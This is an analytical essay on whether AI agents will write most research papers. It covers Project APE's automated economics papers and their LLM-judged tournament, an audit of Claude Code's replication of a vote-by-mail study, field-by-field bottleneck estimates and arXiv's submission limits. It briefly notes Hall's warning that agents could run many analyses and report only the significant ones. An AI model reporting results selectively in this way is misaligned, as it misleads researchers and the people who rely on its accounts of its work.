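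Claude Code runs the pipeline, according to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*. It proposes questions, which other models help rank. It then downloads real data from public sources, writes and runs the analysis scripts, and drafts the manuscript. If it cannot get the data for one question, it is supposed to switch to another rather than make data up. Models from several companies then review the draft's design, theory, tables and figures, and prose. Others write reports like those of journal referees, and Claude Code revises the paper. Automatic checks search the code for invented data and test whether the results can be reproduced. Papers that fail these checks lose points in the project's ranking.

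Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) reports that in February a person still had to answer a few questions before each paper, such as which policy area to study, which method to use and how much risk to take. The agent chose the specific research question within those limits, so the papers were produced almost autonomously. *HLER* (2026), which presents a rival system that keeps people involved, criticises full automation for producing hallucinated hypotheses and for doing too little to check whether a study is feasible.

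The project had 264 papers on 12 February and, according to *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026), 1,000 by 13 April. It added about 12 a day, a rate of about 4,500 a year. Zampa also collected 1.67 million English-language abstracts of economics papers published since 2000, or about 64,000 a year. At that rate, one university project could add about 7% to the average yearly output of economics. But the project posts the papers on its own site, and none has gone through peer review. The lab warns that they "should not be used for evidence-based policy making" (quoted in the catalogue entry *Project APE*, 2026).

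### What the win rate measures

APE ranks its papers in a tournament that includes 43 recent articles by people, nine from the *American Economic Review* and 34 from the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. An LLM picks the better of two papers without being told which one AI wrote. It judges each pair twice, in opposite orders, because the order can affect an LLM's choice. The judge is Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, since a Claude model might prefer Claude's work.

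In February, the AI papers won 3.5% of their matches against human papers. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reports an 82.9% win rate for human papers by April, which implies a rate of about 17% for the AI papers. The AI papers may have improved, but the two rates are not comparable because the project had also replaced its February judge, Gemini 3 Flash.

Neither rate measures how many of the papers an ordinary journal would accept. The *American Economic Review* is one of the most selective journals in economics, so most papers in other journals would presumably lose to its articles too.

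Li's own comparison gives a better idea of the spread. It covers 912 APE papers and 41 of the human ones, and scores idea and execution separately. Li reduced each paper to a summary of 120 to 150 words, from which two LLMs that had learned from past publication decisions estimated the chance that the idea belonged in the top tier. Gemini scored the execution from the full paper, on six criteria. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so one can estimate how many AI papers would meet each standard if they were as good as the human ones.

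| Bar, on both idea and execution | AI papers above it | Expected if they matched the human papers |
|---|---|---|
| The median human score | 0.8% | 25% |
| The 25th percentile of human scores | 8.3% | 56% |
| The lowest human score | 64.1% | About 95% |

By these measures, very few APE papers match a typical article in the two journals, but most are better than the worst scores there.

Measured against the spread of scores, the gap was larger for ideas (2.23) than for execution (0.90), and Li concludes that ideas account for 71% of the total (2.23 / 3.13). This does not mean that weak ideas caused 71% of the lost matches. A paper's rank in the tournament correlated more strongly with its execution (0.40) than with its idea (0.22). The models that scored the ideas were also trained mainly on decisions in management research, not economics.

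Within execution, the AI papers were as good as the human ones at checking whether a result holds under other reasonable choices of method. They were furthest behind at explaining why an effect occurs. They also relied heavily on difference-in-differences, which was the main method in 74% of them, compared with 24% of the human papers. Li suggests that this reliance may also narrow the range of questions studied, because an agent that searches for policy changes to compare will not generate questions that need an experiment or a theoretical model.

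All of these scores come from LLMs, and there is some evidence about what LLM judges miss. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee finance papers from 2024 conferences, then waited two years to see which appeared in the top three finance journals. The model's training data ended before the conferences. A paper that scored one standard deviation higher overall was 44% more likely to appear in one of those journals, an increase of 2.9 percentage points on a base rate of 6.5%.

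That information came from the model's scores for correctness and clarity. Its scores for originality and significance did not predict publication, and giving the model a guide that stresses importance did not help. The newer GPT-5 had the same weakness. APE's judge is supposed to reward novel questions. If it judges novelty as poorly as the models that Lu and colleagues tested, and the AI papers' main weakness is their ideas, the 17% win rate is probably too high. But it could instead be too low, since Zampa notes that the judge may have seen earlier versions of the human papers in training.

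Gemini also did poorly as a judge in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (2026). Havranek and Irsova asked researchers which AI-written reports on their own papers were most useful, and the Gemini judge reversed the researchers' preference. Yanagizawa-Drott planned to have people evaluate APE's papers once there were 1,000. Those evaluations would be much better evidence than any of these scores.

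### Better papers on crowded topics

Zampa tested whether APE does better on topics that economists have already studied a lot, where an LLM has more examples to imitate. He used a program that maps each abstract to a point, with abstracts on similar subjects close together, and measured how crowded the area around each APE paper was.

AI papers in more crowded areas did better in the tournament. Each standard deviation of crowding was associated with a gain of 45 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 83) on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. Among human papers, the gain was 11 points, which is consistent with zero. The average human paper was 480 points ahead of the average AI paper, so crowding explains only a small part of the difference in quality.

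The contrast between AI and human papers is less certain than those two figures suggest. There were only 41 human papers, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant on the Elo scale, though it was on the project's other, more cautious ranking. The judge might also favour familiar topics. Zampa argues that it would then have favoured familiar human papers too, but 41 papers are too few to rule out such a bias. If the pattern holds, agents will add the most papers where there are already many.

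### Hall's paper and the audit

Andy Hall, who made the forecast of "thousands" of papers a year, supplied the most carefully checked example. In 2020, he and three colleagues published a study of universal voting by mail in California, Utah and Washington, where counties adopted it at different times. They found that the policy raised turnout slightly and gave neither party a clear advantage. In January 2026, Hall had Claude Code reproduce the study and extend it from 2018 to 2024. The resulting paper is AI-executed, because Hall set the question and gave detailed instructions.

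Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, then collected the new data himself, without AI, wrote his own code, and compared the results. *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026) reports that Claude reproduced the original estimates exactly and found the right date of adoption for 29 of 30 California counties. The exception was Imperial County, which Straus had also got wrong at first because the official website was unclear. The two datasets were almost identical for the elections that both covered.

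Claude also made errors. It left out the races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington in 2020 and 2024, and it counted an independent candidate in Utah as a Democrat. The missing races had little effect on the estimates, because every county in those two states already had universal voting by mail.

Its work was much weaker where it went beyond the original study. It skipped a comparison between the years before and after 2018, which Hall had asked for. It put unrelated checks into one table with little explanation. In one analysis, the text describes a narrower set of counties than the code uses. It also kept poor records of how it collected the data.

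A check of the code alone would not have found the most serious problem. Claude treated a California county as having universal voting by mail only once it joined a state programme, the Voter's Choice Act. That was correct until 2018. But in 2020 California sent a ballot to every voter because of the pandemic, and it later made this permanent. From 2020 on, every county in all three states had universal voting by mail, so there were no counties without it left for comparison. Straus ran the analysis under both definitions.

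| Effect of voting by mail, in percentage points | Original, to 2018 | Claude, to 2024 | Straus, Claude's definition | Straus, all of California from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic share of the vote | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Turnout | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The last estimate for the Democratic share is still small, but it is three times Claude's. In their summary, Straus and Hall conclude that Claude did "a remarkably good job" and call the missing races Claude's most important error. They do not mention the change in the law, which appears only in Straus's detailed account. Their summary is fair about how accurately Claude carried out the instructions but too kind about the study itself, because a researcher who knew about the 2020 law would have asked whether the extension was worth doing in that form.

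Hall draws a similar lesson about supervision in *The 100x Research Institution*, warning that agents could run many analyses and report only the statistically significant ones. He suggests hiding the results' statistical significance from the person who decides which to pursue. He has built a prototype in which agents propose studies, other models choose among them, and an agent carries them out.

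### What people still supply

*The Paper Factory* (Wilmers and Engzell, 2026) presents a team of agents that can turn one prompt into a complete quantitative paper. The system depends on researchers first writing down their rules of thumb for analysing data, such as checking whether a result disappears when one unusual region is left out. People still supply judgement, but only once, in advance, and the agents can apply it to any number of papers.

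Humans would then contribute very little to each paper, as long as the rules cover the case. A rule such as "check whether the law has changed since the original study" would have caught the problem in Hall's extension, but someone would have had to think of it first. Wilmers and Engzell expect agents to make risky ideas easier to try and to force researchers to spell out what makes a study valuable. They also see problems with the papers' quality and want rules that let others inspect how researchers use such tools.

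AI can also draft papers that involve no statistics. Hall reports that the political philosopher Yascha Mounk had Claude write a political theory paper, giving it one round of general comments on each section. Mounk had a complete draft in under two hours and thought a serious journal could publish it after minor revisions.

### How many social scientists use agents

These demonstrations come from enthusiasts. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 81% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026 had used AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share using coding agents that often was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and about 5% in education and communication.

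Most respondents did not use AI to write papers. Those who used it at all most commonly had it write analysis code, and only a third had ever used it to draft prose. Other evidence suggests that drafting with AI is now fairly common in economics. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis by Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham in which a detector flagged at least one passage as AI-written in about a quarter of recent National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working papers and nearly half of economics papers on arXiv.

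Over the previous six months, people who used agents had posted about 75% more working papers (about half a paper more per person) than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. They had also started about 10% more projects, but there was no sign that they had submitted more papers to journals.

As with the estimates for preprint authors who adopted LLMs, the 75% may partly reflect who chose to use the tools. Agent users were more likely to be early in their careers, male and at a leading university, and the survey does not adjust for earlier output. Respondents also reported their own output. They had joined a study that offered free access to Claude, so the whole sample probably leaned towards people interested in AI.

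The lack of extra journal submissions has at least two possible explanations. Agents had been in wide use for only a few months, and a paper can take much longer than that to reach a journal. Or agents may speed up the early work on a paper but not the final stage of preparing it for referees. If so, AI's share of working papers could rise well before its share of journal articles.

A randomised experiment would avoid the selection problem. Anthropic was still running one when the survey came out in May. The experiment gives researchers access to Claude Code, which Anthropic sells.

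### Whether routine papers are the easy part

Sceptics can accept nearly all of this evidence and still think it shows little about social science because, in their view, agents have automated the papers that were easiest to write. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI One-Shot Papers*, found that 64% of 592 APE papers described their method as difference-in-differences or a close relative, while only about 35% of NBER working papers in comparable fields mention it. He considers it the easiest method to apply mechanically, but thinks applying it well takes a good deal of taste and care. For example, a researcher has to judge whether the two groups being compared would have followed the same trend without the policy, which no formula can establish.

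Crockett (2026) objects that companies do not disclose what they train their models on and change the models without notice, so a study that depends on one may be impossible to repeat. Crockett also fears that researchers who want money from technology companies will choose questions that suit automation. Hall, who is far more optimistic, shares part of this worry. He thinks rewarding work that AI can check could crowd out riskier, more ambitious research.

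Scott Cunningham, an economist at Baylor University who writes about statistical methods, replies that the sceptics have chosen the wrong standard. In *Claude Code 29*, he describes having an agent write a paper on marijuana legalisation and the labour market in about three and a half hours, while he watched Netflix. He argues that the standard should be whether such a paper could get past the editor of a specialist journal, such as the *Journal of Health Economics*, because most economists publish in specialist journals. He thinks it matters little whether the paper could compete at the *American Economic Review*.

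Cunningham's standard is the better one for a forecast about most papers. Much of what social scientists publish is routine, so agents could write a majority of papers without producing an important one. The sceptics' argument is stronger against the claim that AI will soon do most of the valuable research.

Cunningham's standard has not yet been tested. APE's tournament does not test it, because it compares APE's papers with articles from two leading journals, and no editor has judged APE's papers. Passing an editor's first reading would also be weak evidence that a paper was sound. Claude's extension of the vote-by-mail study had accurate data, correct code and plausible estimates, and an editor would have needed to know California election law to see the problem.

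## How fields differ: proofs, computation, laboratories and fieldwork

The papers that agents have produced almost alone come mainly from machine learning and quantitative social science. Most of the world's papers come from other fields, where much of the work is physical. In the sleep study, for example, the visits to schools would take up nearly all the working time if an agent did everything else.

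### The bottleneck formula

Suppose AI takes over a share *a* of the researcher hours in a study, at no cost, and the rest takes as long as before. A study that took 100 hours now takes 100 × (1 − a). Researchers who work the same total hours can therefore finish at most

1 / (1 − a)

times as many studies.

| Share of hours AI takes over | Hours left out of 100 | Greatest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
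| 27% | 73 | 1.4 times |
| 38% | 62 | 1.6 times |
| 52% | 48 | 2.1 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 95% | 5 | 20 times |

Automating the first half of the hours doubles output, and so does raising the automated share from 90% to 95%. The last few steps that people still do therefore matter far more than their share of today's work suggests. Real gains would be smaller because people need time to instruct an agent and check its work.

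The same reasoning applies outside research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation and ask what changes when AI also automates the production of new ideas.

### Anthropic's estimates by field

The first three percentages in the table come from Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), a November report by Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones, Lukas Althoff and colleagues. The team used an LLM to sort 207,049 research sessions from August and September into 7,262 tasks across 34 fields, and also surveyed 528 scientists. In a test on 5,000 synthetic transcripts, the LLM chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time (Park 2026, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*). Comparisons between fields are therefore more reliable than comparisons between single tasks.

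| Activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Drafting a manuscript was the most common task in both products. The scientists in the survey thought ideas mattered most to their results, followed by data gathering, but they used Claude comparatively little for either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) gives some of the company's explanations: gathering data often requires physical work, some scientists prefer to think up their own ideas, and a session about something else may include ideas that the LLM did not label as such.

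Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of Claude Code research sessions. Chemists and medical researchers account for a smaller share of Claude use than of researchers.

The team estimated how much work AI could take over using a five-level scale from no AI involvement to full automation, with the levels counted as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the human hours. They assigned each task a level according to how good AI was at it. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a detailed account by a Chinese technology outlet, gives the result as 27% to 52% of the hours in a new study, with a median of 38%. The team also estimated by what multiple output could grow on the same research budget.

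| Field | Today's AI, if everyone used it | AI does 75% of non-physical work | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | 7 | 15–16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | Almost 8 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2–3 | 3–4 |

To reach the limit of about 16 times, AI would have to do all the work that isn't physical, including choosing the question, reading, designing the study, analysing the data and writing the paper. The limit depends on the cost of AI. The team assumed that an agent costs $30 an hour and a researcher $95, and that an agent can do an hour of a researcher's work in 12 minutes. Work that used to cost $95 would then cost $6, so the same money would buy nearly 16 times as much. If AI cost half as much, the limit would double.

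Biology, chemistry and materials science cannot get near that limit because 38% to 41% of their research hours are physical, compared with about 4% in most fields. The arts involve little physical work, but today's AI would raise their output only 1.35 times. 新智元 attributes this to their reliance on interpretation, which is hard to train models to do.

### Checking the estimates against the formula

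Anthropic's figures include the cost of AI, which the simple formula leaves out. If AI does each hour's work for a sixteenth of a researcher's cost, the gain becomes

1 / ((1 − a) + a/16)

The formula gives 1.3 for 27%, 1.6 for 38% and 2.0 for 52%. These results are close to the reported gains from today's AI, which range from 1.35 in the arts to 2.02 in statistics.

The gains reported in the more ambitious scenarios are larger than the share of work automated should allow. If 40% of the hours in chemistry are physical and AI does the rest at no cost, output can grow to at most 2.5 times its original level, or 2.3 times after paying for the AI. The reported figure is 3 to 4 times. In computer science, automating 75% of the work should allow at most a fourfold gain, but the reported gain is almost eightfold.

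The formula assumes a fixed recipe, in which every study needs as many physical hours as before. Economic models often relax this, so that people use more of whatever has become cheap and less of everything else. A chemist might simulate more compounds and make fewer of them. With a moderate amount of such substitution (an elasticity of 0.5, in economists' terms), the gain for a field with 40% physical work is

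1 / (0.4 + 0.6 × √(1/16))² = 1 / 0.55² ≈ 3.3

This is inside the reported range. Anthropic's team may have used another value or another model, but a fixed recipe cannot produce the team's figure for chemistry. The gap in computer science may also arise because AI does part of the work that it doesn't fully automate. If AI fully automated three-quarters of the work and did half of the rest, people would do only an eighth, and the simple formula would allow a gain of 8.

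Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) stresses that nobody has observed any of these gains. The model also leaves out much of the cost of equipment and materials. That cost would probably rise with the number of experiments, so even 3 to 4 times may be too high for laboratory fields.

None of this is a forecast of AI's share of papers, since AI could do 52% of the hours of work on every statistics paper without any of those papers being AI-executed.

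Some outside evidence supports the computer science figure of 1.96. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigated how much Anthropic's research had sped up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's report as showing that progress at Anthropic has already exceeded twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but did not work on that investigation. The match may be a coincidence, because METR was measuring progress in AI's capabilities, not the number of studies.

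### What Google and OpenAI found

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google's study *AI in Science*. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. The study also examined 15 million interactions with Gemini and more than 2,600 specialised models, such as those that predict protein structures.

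Saving seven hours of a 40-hour week, or 17.5%, allows 1.2 times the output by the simple formula. But Anthropic's team estimated that teaching, reviewing and other duties take 63.4% of researchers' time, which would leave about 15 hours a week for research. If all seven hours were saved from those 15, research output could be 1.9 times as high. The scientists in Google's survey may spend more than 15 hours a week on research, so the true figure could be anywhere between 1.2 and 1.9.

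The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent verifying AI's output, and a drift towards safer questions. One would expect a backlog if AI speeds up proposing hypotheses but not testing them. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and validation.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study also from November, shows how closely scientists supervise AI when it assists their research. It analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for a clarification, a check or a revision, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. A missing follow-up does not mean that nobody checked, since a scientist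 may test the answer in the laboratory or correct it by hand. Scientists often let AI propose broad directions, but when developing a specific research question they usually supplied the idea themselves.

All three studies come from companies that sell AI to researchers. Their participants also lean towards people who like the product. OpenAI's participants had signed up for a special ChatGPT plan, and most of the scientists in Anthropic's survey already used AI actively. The reported savings and optimism are therefore less reliable than the findings about what AI does not speed up. Google and Anthropic both found that physical work holds research back, and neither has an obvious commercial reason to exaggerate that.

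### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics involves almost no physical work, and a computer can check its results. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from the rules, so nobody has to take the argument on trust. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant.

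AI solved several famous problems in the last months of 2026. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI had a version in Lean the next day and published both proofs in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

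The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude helped with, followed in November, and Claude's five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem followed in December. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved transformation) on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. A formal version of the proof passed computer checks, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

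AI has progressed so far in mathematics partly because checking a candidate solution costs little. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that methods which generate and score huge numbers of candidate solutions have improved bounds on problems open for decades. If one attempt in 10,000 works, a system can make 10,000 attempts when checking is free, but the same search would cost $1 million if each attempt needed a $100 laboratory test.

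Anthropic's study found a similar pattern across all fields. It ranked research tasks by how well AI does them, using an LLM's judgments of pairs of tasks, much as chess players are ranked from their games. Tasks tended to rank higher if they suited reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback by trial and error (a correlation of 0.78). Tasks suit this method when software can simulate them or check the result quickly. Tasks that involve more physical work tended to rank lower (−0.57).

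Solving famous problems adds few papers, though. Even the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on one day in October equal about 0.02% of a year's world output by the NCSES count. AI could be writing most mathematics papers quite soon, because mathematics needs no laboratory and computers can check much of the work, but the field is too small to affect the world total much.

### Calculations in physics

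Much of theoretical physics is calculation, and current models do it very well. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. Several answers that the researchers first marked wrong were right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. The problems were all well defined, so the test did not measure whether the model could choose a calculation worth doing.

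*Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes a much longer calculation. Von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who writes the 4 gravitons blog, wanted to see an LLM do something he knew was hard from having tried something similar. He challenged AI companies with a problem from his old subfield, and within a month Claude had solved it by computing a nine-loop amplitude. Physicists use amplitudes to predict how particles scatter, and each extra loop makes the prediction more precise and the calculation much harder. He chose a computation because, he argues, new ideas drive progress in mathematics, and nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it.

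Agents can also take a calculation from one field and apply it in many others. Matthew Schwartz, the Harvard physicist who expects LLMs to surpass human intelligence within five years, built a toolkit for exact calculations called BootLoops, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the connections were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable at first, so Schwartz worked with specialists to steer the toolkit towards questions that mattered in their fields. Without their help, he could presumably have produced many papers that were correct but interested few readers.

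Both accounts are guest posts on Anthropic's website, and Anthropic is unlikely to publish stories of failure. The nine-loop result is still persuasive, because von Hippel set the challenge before anyone knew whether Claude could meet it.

### Laboratories

Anthropic's clearest laboratory result is in protein design. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, and many medicines work this way. In *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two Claude models designed binders for 15 targets in sessions of 24 or 48 hours. The models chose where on each target the binder should attach, ran specialised protein models, and picked the most promising designs. People chose the targets and wrote a long prompt beforehand, but during the sessions they only approved access requests and kept the computers running. Two outside companies then made and tested the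 proteins.

Of 1,320 designs, 354 worked, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one success. The success rate was between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and setup, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. Results varied a lot by target, and none of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein was a confirmed success.

Designing a binder used to take weeks or months, and testing it in a laboratory still takes weeks. If each step took five weeks, cutting the design to two days would make the whole project a little under twice as fast.

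Better designs can also reduce the physical work. At a success rate of 12.5%, a team has to test about 80 designs to get ten binders, but at 35% it has to test about 29. A laboratory field could therefore gain more than the fixed-recipe formula allows. The comparison is approximate because most of the targets were standard ones that protein designers had already studied extensively.

In a chemistry example from the same post, Claude analysed a contract laboratory's raw measurements of one compound in 23 minutes, and its results agreed with the laboratory's. Anthropic notes that the laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement. But the laboratory's records show only about two minutes of hands-on processing for a measurement of this kind, so most of the four days must have been waiting, which a faster analysis would not have shortened by much.

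Robots could take over some of the physical work. If they did half of it in a field where it takes 40% of the time, people would still spend 20% on it, and the greatest possible gain would rise from 2.5 times to 5. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and at past rates of price decline that share would take 40 years to reach 10%. These figures cover the whole economy, and robots will probably spread faster in laboratories, which are more controlled than building sites and where much of the work is repetitive. Even so, the prices are a reason to doubt that robots will do most laboratory work within a few years.

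Biology also has a restriction that mathematics lacks. In August, Anthropic was withholding Claude Fable 5's protein design abilities from general users because the same abilities could help someone develop a biological weapon.

### Clinical trials and fieldwork

Some studies take a long time however little work they involve. Suppose a clinical trial needs a year to set up, follows its patients for five years, and needs another year for analysis and writing. If AI cut the first and last years to a month each, the trial would still take five years and two months, down from seven years. Nobody can shorten the follow-up, because its purpose is to find out how patients are doing after five years.

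Hospitals could run more trials at once, but they would need more patients, staff and money. Anthropic itself says that many of the obstacles to faster drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with scientific ability. For a forecast about the next few years, the delay matters even more than these resources. A trial with five years of follow-up that will report in 2029 had to enrol its patients by 2024. AI can still write the reports of current trials, but it can add hardly any new long trials to the literature before the 2030s.

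Fieldwork has similar limits. An ecologist studying how a bird breeds gets one season a year, and the sleep study has to wait for schools to change their timetables. An anthropologist may spend a year living in the community under study, which may partly explain why Anthropic's team estimated the gain from today's AI in anthropology at only 1.36 times.

Zitnik expects that AI in biomedicine will have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy results. She suggests that scientists choose which experiments to run, while AI revises the hypotheses as results come in and records which result bears on which hypothesis. If laboratories work that way, people will still determine how fast research proceeds.

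### Where most papers come from

About four-fifths of the world's papers come from outside computer science and social science, mostly from health research, engineering and the natural sciences.

A rough guess is that 36% of all papers report work that people can do entirely on a computer. This counts all of computer science and social science (together 19% of papers), half of engineering (9%), and a fifth of everything else outside the health sciences (8%). The guess is too high for social science, where some researchers run experiments or do fieldwork, and too low for health sciences, where many papers analyse existing records. A more cautious estimate of 19% would count only computer science and social science.

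If the number of papers stayed the same and AI produced papers that researchers would otherwise have written themselves, AI would need to produce the following share of the remaining papers to reach half of the total.

| AI's share of computational papers | Needed elsewhere, if 36% of papers are computational | Needed elsewhere, if 19% are |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22% | 38% |
| 75% | 36% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

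If the number of papers in each field stays the same, AI therefore cannot produce a majority unless it also produces at least a fifth, and perhaps more than a third, of the papers in laboratory, clinical and field research. Growth in computational papers would change this. If they made up 36% of the total and their number doubled, with AI producing all of them, AI would produce 53% of the new total even if it produced nothing elsewhere. If they started at 19%, their number would have to grow more than fourfold for AI to reach a majority this way.

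Physical work limits how many papers a laboratory field can publish, but it does not necessarily limit the share that are AI-executed, because a chemistry paper can count as AI-executed even if people ran every experiment. A forecaster who also required AI to run the experiments would classify that paper as AI-assisted, and would have little reason to expect most chemistry papers to be AI-executed before robots do most of the laboratory work.

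### Papers from data already collected

The bottleneck formula also assumes that each paper needs its own data, but agents can write papers from data that others have collected, as they do in the social sciences.

Suppose a laboratory study takes 100 hours of staff time, 40 of them for physical work. If AI does the other 60 hours of work, the laboratory can publish 2.5 times as many papers with the same staff hours. If agents then write four different papers from each experiment, each paper needs only ten physical hours, and the laboratory publishes ten times as many papers as it did originally while running only 2.5 times as many experiments.

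Health research has a great deal of such data in surveys, patient registries and hospital records. The American health survey used in the formulaic papers could support thousands more without new participants. New experiments add more data. Anthropic has released the test results for its protein designs, and anyone could now have an agent look for patterns in them.

This is a strong reply to the claim that laboratories and clinics will prevent an AI majority if one counts papers, but a weaker one if one counts discoveries. Each new paper on an old dataset is likely to find less than the one before, and many of the health survey papers repeated one another. Existing data also cannot settle questions that nobody collected data to answer, so agents could publish many papers while the backlog of untested hypotheses kept growing. Anthropic warned in its survey of social scientists that agents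 could "exacerbate congestion in the scholarly record", and the risk is at least as great in medicine, which has far more papers and plenty of public data.

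## Whether journals and repositories can absorb the papers

Agents could write several papers from every public dataset, but most counts would include those papers only if a journal, conference or repository accepted them. The NCSES figure covers peer-reviewed work, so an editor or a conference committee has to approve each paper. Even arXiv, which posts papers without peer review, has volunteers check that each submission fits its category and meets basic scholarly standards, as 闻乐 (2026) explains for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. FARS and Project APE avoided these checks by posting their papers on their own websites, but few counts would include papers posted there.

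Jiang notes that editors at business and management journals often reject 40% to 70% of manuscripts before any referee sees them, usually after reading little more than the title, abstract and cover letter. The rest need referees, and surveys suggest that more than half of those invited now decline. AI can write a manuscript overnight, but the supply of editors and willing referees grows slowly.

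### arXiv's limit

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month, across all subjects combined. Boboris explains that there used to be an obvious practical limit to how many papers one person could produce, and moderators dealt individually with anyone far above it. AI has removed that limit. arXiv calls the new rule a stopgap while it works out what rate is reasonable and improves its moderation tools. Submissions in September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers.

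Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result. Such a paper can take little effort to produce. 闻乐 reports that the researcher Raphael Wimmer used an AI tool to write up, in 54 seconds, an experiment he had never carried out.

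arXiv had already tried other measures. Its founder, Paul Ginsparg, shared a graph with Data & Society that shows the rejection rate rising after ChatGPT's release. In late 2025 arXiv stopped taking unpublished review and position papers in computer science. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had previously been enough. The one-year suspensions followed in May. They require "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", in words that CERN Courier quotes from arXiv's scientific director. One example is a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

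A careful author can delete such a note, so the suspensions mostly catch careless people. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, research integrity campaigner Anna Abalkina welcomed the suspensions but said that science has many rules and few ways to enforce them. The monthly limit is much easier to enforce, because nobody has to judge who or what wrote a paper.

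Rejected papers count towards the limit, but papers the submitter withdraws before arXiv announces them do not. arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines. The limit applies only to the submitter, so co-authors keep their own allowance. telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. Avasthi objects that a paper mill could do the same, while a laboratory with three papers ready at once after two years' work, or a student posting thesis chapters, might have to wait.

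The limit restricts individuals much more than it restricts the total. A researcher who produced thousands of papers a year, as Hall imagined, could post only 24 of them. But the 42,152 submissions of October, the first month under the limit, could have come from about 21,000 people submitting two each. About 147,000 people could post 3.5 million papers a year, the NCSES figure for the whole world, within the limit. If 20,000 people submit one paper a month and AI enables each to write two, the total doubles without anyone exceeding the limit.

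arXiv wanted the rule to save its moderators' time, and 42,000 papers from people who submit one or two each may take less time to check than 40,000 that include hundreds of bad papers from a few authors. October's higher total therefore doesn't show that the rule failed.

SocArXiv, a repository for the social sciences, paused new submissions about AI in November 2025 and turned such papers away for about three months, according to its director, Philip N. Cohen, quoted by Price (2026) in *Repositories*. SocArXiv released a policy on AI in March 2026. A pause like this reduces the moderators' work but has little effect on AI agents that write about other subjects, such as elections or wages.

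### Cunningham's calculation for economics journals

Journals limit publication more than submission. Cunningham, in *Claude Code 27*, estimates that about 12,000 research-active economists make 39,000 submissions a year to 87 journals, which have room for about 3,800 articles, an overall acceptance rate of 9.7%. He supposes that AI makes manuscripts so easy to produce that submissions rise fivefold while the number of places stays the same. The acceptance rate would then fall to 1.9% overall, and from 5% to 1% or lower at the top five journals.

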